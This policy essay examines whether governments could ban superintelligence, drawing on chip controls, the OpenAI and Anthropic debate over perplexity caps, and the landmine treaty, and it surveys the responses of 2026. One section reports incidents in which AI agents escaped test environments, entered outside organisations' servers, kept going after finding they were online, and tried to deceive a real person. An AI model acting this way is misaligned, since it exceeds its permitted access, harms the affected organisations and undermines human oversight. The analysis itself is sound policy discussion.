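The condition for accepting a ban (G > U + C + R) assumes the forbidden capability is valuable to the state giving it up. Superintelligence may be different, because a system that escaped control would harm its owner too. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building it. If so, U, the value of having the capability, is negative, and a government should refuse to build it even without a treaty.

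Suppose a state would gain 20 from superintelligence that it controlled and lose 200 if control failed. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier table.

| Chance that control fails | U |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 200 = 17.8 |
| 5% | 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 9 |
| 10% | 0.90 × 20 − 0.10 × 200 = −2 |

A government will be reluctant to give up superintelligence if the chance of failure is 1%, because it then looks like an ordinary powerful weapon, but at 10% it is not worth having. Two governments with the same companies, data centres and lobbyists could therefore reach opposite decisions because their scientific advisers disagree about this risk. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that even this should be enough to motivate a treaty. But they concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor China was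 worried enough to agree to one.

New evidence could quickly change U in either direction. A serious accident might persuade a government that control is harder than it thought. Several years of good behavior from powerful models would have the opposite effect, even if that behavior were weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do.

### Why delay matters

Supporters of a ban now point to how few suppliers the industry has. According to Miotti, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them, and Nvidia designs most of them. The data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

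The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. In Chapter 8 of his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that chips are even easier to control, because manufacturers can build rules into them. A chip could report its location, refuse to connect to chips that are not on an approved list, or stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed its licence. Phones already use similar features to block unapproved software and to make themselves useless if stolen.

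These features are not ready to support a treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that developing versions that could resist a capable state would take two to five years, and installing them would take further time. Until then, inspectors would have to find the chips and get physical access to them. A site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and think that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

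More data centres do not necessarily make a ban harder to enforce, since the biggest are the hardest to hide. The greater danger to enforcement is that a dangerous model might no longer need a big data centre. Miotti thinks this could happen within a few years as algorithms improve and chips become more efficient, and that terrorists might eventually be able to build superintelligence. The number of unregistered chips also keeps growing. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments may build them once they see what is at stake.

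Waiting could also change what inspectors have to look for. The draft mostly controls training and lets people run existing models freely. If somebody trains a model that can cause a catastrophe, or that can do much of the work of AI research, governments will also have to control who runs it and for what. That would take far more intrusive monitoring and affect every business that uses AI.

None of this proves that a ban would work today. A Chinese leader might see a supply chain controlled by the United States and its partners as a reason to build another one rather than accept inspections. The figure of a threefold yearly improvement comes from a 2024 study of language models, so the rate could now be higher or lower. But the argument for acting early does not depend on the exact rate, because the same inspectors will be able to prevent less each year as long as the computing needed for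 a given ability keeps falling.

Some of the proposals would only delay superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called in July 2026 for delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group proposed slowing research, making companies disclose more and spreading power across more companies and countries. Investors would accept a delay of about fourteen years more easily than a permanent ban, but much of their equipment would wear out before the delay ended.

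### Jet engines in 1920

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has compared banning superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920, before anyone had built one. Engineers later made jet engines very safe by building them, testing them and correcting what went wrong, which a ban would have prevented. Lawmakers in 1920 would also have had to guess what to prohibit. If they had limited the power of all aircraft engines, they would have held back ordinary aviation to prevent a machine they did not understand.

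The same objection applies to the computing limit in MIRI's treaty. LeCun has long argued that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence. If superintelligence comes from another method, the treaty could restrict language models and still fail to prevent it. Scher and colleagues admit that other approaches would probably need much less computing and that the agreement would fail if one of them succeeded. They would therefore restrict research into those approaches too, which makes the ban even broader.

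One reply is that nobody in 1920 had large factories, thousands of engineers and a public plan to build jet engines. A ban that year would have come nineteen years before the first jet aircraft flew. Several AI companies, by contrast, say they are building superintelligence, and they may not be far from a major step towards it. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in the algorithms used to train AI could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

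Supporters of a ban also reply that an air crash kills the people on board, and investigators can study the wreckage before the next flight. They fear that the first serious failure of a superintelligence could leave no chance to learn from it. This answers LeCun only if the fear is justified, which he denies. But it does show that his comparison assumes engineers will get to learn from their mistakes, which is the main point in dispute.

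The declaration of 1899 is a closer precedent from aviation than the jet engine. It covered explosives dropped from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". Because the delegates described what a machine would do, their rule applied to aeroplanes before anyone had flown one. Their successors let the rule lapse because they wanted to use aeroplanes.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

In late November 2026 OpenAI, one of the companies with the most to lose from a ban, proposed limits of its own. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's scores, although they help competitors see how far the company has got. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, built on his suggestion in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of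 the future*.

Altman and Brockman want limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

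This differs from the October 2025 statement, which would keep developers from building superintelligence at all until its conditions are met. OpenAI treats superintelligence as a matter of degree and asks how much of it people can safely live with. It wants to keep building more capable AI in the meantime.

The proposal still counts against the view that investors always oppose limits. OpenAI says it paused its most capable work in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". A company in that position gains from a rule that makes its rivals pause too. But a limit without a number is easy to propose, and the companies' support for one will be tested when they have to choose the number.

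### How perplexity works

A language model reads text in small pieces, called tokens, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token that actually came next, its perplexity over N tokens is

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ]

If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A better model might give the correct token a probability of one in four, for a perplexity of 4. The expression inside the brackets is the model's loss, so either measure can be calculated from the other. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that developers agreed not to go below.

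A limit on perplexity, unlike one on computing, would take account of better algorithms. If a company found a way to train an equally good model with a third of the operations, the model would fall under MIRI's limit more easily, but its perplexity would be the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity a much better guide than computing for this reason.

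Recent Claude models show the problem with counting training operations. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. A treaty with a threshold of 10^26 would have missed these models. MIRI's threshold is a hundred times lower, so it would catch many more.

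Nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes dangerous. The scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and which test text it uses, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. A neutral body could partly solve this problem by testing every company's models on the same hidden text.

### Kaplan's answer

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he found three faults with basing a limit on loss.

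Perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks such as mathematics and programming. This can make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity, the figure OpenAI wants to limit. The scores below combine results from many tests and are the ones Kaplan used, as 凤凰网科技 and Lorica report them.

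| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit between these loss figures would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If companies had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have made most of the progress of those years. Pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict OpenAI more now than it would have in 2023.

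Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to say whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

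His third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This concern applies less to MIRI's draft, which also counts the operations used in reinforcement learning.

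Kaplan would keep perplexity as one measure, alongside how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a time after training a new model before using it to develop more powerful AI. That would be a use ban, which a company could adopt without giving up the model.

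Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might prefer a limit that suits its own methods, so its objections deserve some suspicion. But people with no such interest have raised similar ones. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a study of models that anyone can download, estimates that models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the leading ones (range 35% to 75%). If the result also holds for the big companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

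Half speed would still help anyone who wants more time. Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project support the limit despite its faults, because companies could amend it later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so capabilities could jump if the limit was lifted or somebody broke it. Thieves could also pass the methods to a developer that had never agreed to the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining too, as MIRI's draft does.

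They also think it plausible that more reinforcement learning alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a better AI researcher than any human, and that it could then design more intelligent systems despite a cap on perplexity. If so, the cap by itself is already too late to prevent superintelligence, although nobody has built it yet. A limit on reinforcement learning, or on letting AI do AI research, could still come in time.

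## Bans that come after investment

A cap on perplexity may already be too late to prevent superintelligence, but a late ban can still succeed. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Armies had laid these mines in large numbers since the Second World War, and more than 50 countries had made them. By the time of the ban, the mines had passed all four thresholds: they existed, governments had paid for them, soldiers had used them, and many defence plans relied on them.

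The treaty also goes further than the protocol on blinding lasers, which came much earlier in the weapon's development. Members may not use, make, keep or sell anti-personnel mines, and they must destroy their stocks and clear their minefields. The treaty therefore bans the capability as well as its use. Premise 1, that bans succeed before investment and rarely after it, is therefore at most a tendency.

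### How governments gave up landmines

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Starting late helped the campaign in one way, because people could already see what mines did. Mines stay active for decades after a war, and a common estimate in the mid-1990s was that they killed or injured about 26,000 people a year, mostly civilians. Survivors could speak to diplomats themselves, whereas opponents of blinding lasers had to rely on the memory of gas victims from the First World War to create moral shock.

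Soldiers had doubts about the weapon too. In 1996 the ICRC published a study of 26 conflicts by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, who found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. That year, 15 retired American commanders publicly supported a ban, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. Their testimony lowered U, the value of having the weapon, in the condition for accepting a ban (G > U + C + R).

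C, the political cost of stopping, was also fairly low. Decades of investment had created reliance on mines but not a rich industry to defend them, because a simple mine cost as little as $3 to make. Most of the money invested in AI, by contrast, is only a few years old, but the sums are enormous. How much people still stand to lose matters more than how long ago the investment began.

The campaign also needed a different way of negotiating. The review conference that adopted the laser protocol in 1995 could not agree to ban mines and settled in May 1996 for tighter rules on their use. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a full ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of the following year. Austria supplied a draft. Negotiators in Oslo in September 1997 could decide by a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block the text.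 The United States asked for an exception for the Korean Peninsula, among other changes, and stayed out when the others refused.

Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas also stayed out, so the treaty never bound most of the countries with the largest stocks. It still did a great deal of good. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and clearing a field makes it safer for the people who farm it regardless of what Russia stockpiles.

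Unlike the landmine ban, a treaty on superintelligence would need the leading powers from the start. If a hundred countries without a leading AI company promised not to build it, the companies that might build it could carry on as before. A treaty on autonomous weapons is an intermediate case, because it would protect people from the armies that joined, but those armies would worry about fighting one that hadn't. The landmine ban is good evidence that governments can give up a weapon they already rely on, but only weak evidence that a ban can work when it depends on the leading powers joining at the outset.

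### Five governments change their minds

In March 2025 Lithuania left the treaty on cluster munitions. According to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control and the regulation of inhumane weapons*, no state had withdrawn from a humanitarian arms control treaty before. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then announced that they would leave the landmine treaty, citing the war between Russia and Ukraine. All five had left by 20 February 2026.

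The condition for accepting a ban helps explain why these countries joined and why they left. For Finland, G was close to zero from the beginning, because the treaty did not bind Russia, the rival Finland worried about. Finland still joined in 2012, long after most of Europe. The most likely explanation is that C was negative, because staying out embarrassed the government among its allies more than joining upset its officers. The numbers below are invented.

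| Finland's position | G | U | C | R | U + C + R | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | Join |
| 2025 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Leave |

The table changes only U. Russia's invasion made a large land war in Europe plausible again, and Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. In reality, C probably rose too, because voters who feared an invasion had less patience with the ban.

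About 3% of the more than 160 countries that had joined the treaty by 2025 left it. These departures matter more than their number suggests because a ban on a weapon is tested mainly in countries that expect to need it, and most members did not share a border with Russia or its ally Belarus. SIPRI also describes a wider change, with many states now putting military advantage ahead of arms control.

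Premise 1 needs a further correction, because a ban that comes after investment can succeed and then later fail without any new investment if governments come to think the weapon is more useful. Finland joined the mine ban treaty in 2012 despite its earlier spending on mines. That spending doesn't explain its return to the weapon in 2025, since it had destroyed about a million mines and has to pay for new ones.

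The treaty's exit clause requires a member to give six months' notice, and a member that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. The five governments left while at peace, as the clause allows. Six months is long enough for other countries to react before a departing member has rebuilt a stockpile. The same notice period would offer much less protection under a ban on autonomous weapons, because an army that had kept its drones and given up only the autonomous software could write new software during those months and install it on the last day. Notice would be more useful for a limit on very large training runs, because assembling the chips and training the model both take time and other governments might see them happening.

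Governments have come to see mines as more useful, and the same is happening with AI. Software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in a day, which is stronger evidence of military usefulness than landmines had in 1997. So if governments accept limits on AI after investing in it, it will probably be because they have become more afraid of it.

### Tests that reached the outside world

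In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for information to help them finish a task. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that the environment was supposed to be highly isolated and that OpenAI had loosened the models' safeguards for the test. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, called the incident a warning shot.

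Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. None of the organisations had noticed. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), the models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests, the models did have access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

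In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its agents had acted outside the limits of a test. They had not escaped, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. It had also switched off some of their safeguards, and some of their instructions were wrong. Across 122 runs with seven models, the institute counted 19 actions outside the limits, including attempts to deceive a real person. All 19 came from ten runs, and 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. It had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time.

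Experts disagree about how much the faulty tests explain. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of AI going rogue hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, is more worried. He points out that agents from several companies kept taking unauthorised routes, although the companies have billions of dollars in financial incentives to prevent it.

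The details partly support both Mitchell and Hobbhahn. Anthropic's misunderstanding explains how its models reached the internet, but not why the older ones kept going after finding evidence that they were online, while the newest one stopped. In the British tests, some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task properly. Better-run tests would prevent most such incidents if Mitchell is right. But if Hobbhahn is right, careful testing will not be enough, and the case for limiting what companies build becomes stronger.

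These incidents were weak normative shocks. Nobody was maimed or blinded, and the main victims were companies. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, noted that OpenAI also benefits from frightening stories, because investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. One poll cannot show how much of that support for slowing down the incidents caused.

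### What companies and governments did next

In March 2026, before any of these disclosures, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* suggested that rapid progress towards global rules might become possible only after a crisis. The table lists the main responses since July.

| Response | Whom does it bind? | What does it forbid or ask for? | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
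| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | OpenAI, for as long as it chose | Stopped some of its own work for up to two weeks | The September pause was a direct response to a new incident; the August one followed the first disclosures |
| Call led by Finland and Norway, September | Nobody | Testing, shared standards, perhaps a new institution | Refers to them |
| White House Accord, September | Nobody in law | Internal controls and outside audits | Wording matches them |
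| *Qiushi* essay, November | Nobody | A warning, with no prohibition | Describes similar behaviour |
| Guterres's request, November | Nobody | A framework for managing risks, within a year | Asks countries to share information about incidents |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in November | Nobody yet | Human oversight, disclosure, independent checks | Followed them; would cover disclosure of incidents |

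OpenAI's pauses are the only item in the table that stopped any activity. On 18 August, about four weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, the company announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. The pauses show that a company with large investments will sometimes accept a loss for safety. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when to start again, and it gave up no capability.

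The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed on 29 September, covers more of the industry. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI, so the title does not mean that the accord restricts superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have: controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that oversees the rest. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

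One sentence in the accord comes close to a red line: it says companies should ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". Three of the six signatories had recently disclosed incidents of this kind, so the accord was clearly a response to them. But the word "unintended" leaves the company to decide what is acceptable. A company that meant its model to break into a system would not breach the sentence, even if the system's owner had never agreed to it. The rule on self-replication discussed earlier avoids this gap by requiring permission from both the AI's operator and the computer's owner.

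In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) complains more broadly that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord has since become somewhat more concrete. On 3 December the White House said the companies would set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An auditor with a published standard can embarrass a company that fails to meet it, but the company would still be free to train whatever it liked.

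Demands outside the United States were for government oversight and were no more prohibitive. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), drafted by Finland and Norway, mentions AI systems getting round testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. It calls for mandatory testing, for governments to share reports of serious incidents, and possibly for a new international body, but does not say what states should do if that body convenes them. The signatories included Estonia, Finland and Latvia, three of the countries that had just left the landmine treaty. Signing committed them to very little, and none of them is home to a leading AI developer that would have to change its plans.

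The British proposal is at an earlier stage. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The proposal does not yet contain a ban, though a promise to keep humans in control could eventually become a ban on systems that nobody can control. Burnham's emphasis on self-improvement suggests that he was concerned about more than the summer's failed tests.

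*Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published its essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), the same month. It warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not change any law, and China's leaders could have several motives for publishing it, including the wish to slow a rival that is ahead. But it may matter more than some of the declarations, because a fear of losing control lowers U and could make a treaty worth signing.

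### Movement towards limits, or a substitute for them

An optimist can read these months as evidence that heavy investment does not prevent limits, since companies would be unlikely to ask for restrictions if their investors always blocked them. In July none of these measures existed. By early December the companies with the most to lose had agreed to outside audits, one of them had twice interrupted its own work, and OpenAI's leaders had proposed limits on how capable AI may become. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's models had broken into, had also briefed the UN Security Council. All three asked for international cooperation and common testing standards, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026).

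On a pessimistic reading, companies and governments have turned to voluntary measures because prohibition is out of reach. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, came close to saying so at the General Assembly. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, quotes him as saying that it is "too late to call for a halt", because of superpower rivalry and the "huge financial incentives" of companies that already have advanced models. This is the argument that the window has closed, yet he went on to propose a UN framework convention, a treaty that sets out principles and institutions and leaves the details for later, as governments did with climate change. He also asked for clear limits on what autonomous systems can do.

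The circumstances of the White House Accord support the pessimists. Trump repeated his support for building data centres rapidly on the same occasion. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with him, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, who gave $25 million. This is how one would expect investment to raise C. But the donations may not have shaped the accord, since Trump had his own reasons for opposing international control of AI.

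If investment were the main thing holding governments back from a prohibition, those with little invested should have been the most willing to ask for one. Kenya, Moldova and Iceland have no large AI companies to protect, but they signed a call for testing and standards. They may have been seeking wording that richer countries would accept, or they may hope to benefit from more capable AI themselves. The incidents also pointed more directly towards careful testing than towards a ban. When a laboratory fails to take a precaution, the obvious remedy is to require that precaution, and people would recommend this even if nobody had invested in AI.

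Those who did ask for prohibition were mostly campaigners. Aguirre, for the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME the same week, Miotti (2026) argued for acting now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The history of landmines gives his argument some support. The campaign to ban them could point to new victims every year until governments agreed, but nobody can count on superintelligence causing a long series of survivable accidents. The weakness of his case is that the summer's incidents involved existing models in badly run tests. They are evidence that companies can temporarily lose control of an AI agent, but only indirect evidence about a system far beyond human ability.

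Voluntary steps can also lead to a ban. In 1992, five years before the landmine treaty, the US Congress suspended exports of anti-personnel mines. Other countries then adopted their own restrictions, and Belgium outlawed the mines entirely in 1995. This is encouraging for the optimists, but the early measures on landmines were laws, whereas companies can drop the promises they made in 2026. The United States, which moved first, also never joined the treaty. It promised in 2014 to stop using the mines outside the Korean Peninsula, then withdrew that promise in 2020.

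The record so far supports a narrower conclusion than either reading. After investing, companies have still accepted burdens that leave their plans intact, such as an audit or an eleven-day pause, but none has yet accepted a limit that would make its data centres less valuable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports disagreement over what should follow the accord. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The accord mentions possible future laws. A law that made the accord's audits a condition for training larger models would be good evidence for the optimists, because the signatories would be giving up something they could not take back.

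### The end-of-2026 deadline

With less than four weeks left in 2026, governments have not reached the agreement that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* called for by the end of the year. None of the responses since July would qualify, because none sets a red line that binds states.

Governments have also not met the organisers' easier test, which is a resolution or joint statement that leads to negotiations. The Finnish and Norwegian call asks them only to explore a new institution. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons could have produced one of the red lines. They ended in November with an agreement to keep talking for two more years, which Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) described as softened. That month Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns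 lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

António Guterres asked for a framework within a year at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to Xinhua, the summit's own call to action was mainly about investing in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also wanted support for an international effort to keep advanced models under human control, but the summit did not start negotiations on a prohibition.

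The Global Call gave governments about 15 months, which was not absurdly short. Axworthy had allowed 14 for the landmine treaty, and it was ready on time. But Axworthy was a foreign minister inviting other governments to negotiate, whereas the Global Call came from civil society groups. The governments he invited had already agreed on which weapon to ban, while the Global Call left governments to choose what to ban from ten examples. Most importantly, he could go ahead without the United States, Russia and China.

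Most of the AI red lines require persuading at least two of those three. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) cites the AI100 study project's view that rules on AI risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. In mid-November, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A treaty among willing governments could still restrict their own armies and companies, and the larger powers could join later. Finland joined the landmine treaty 15 years after the others had signed it.
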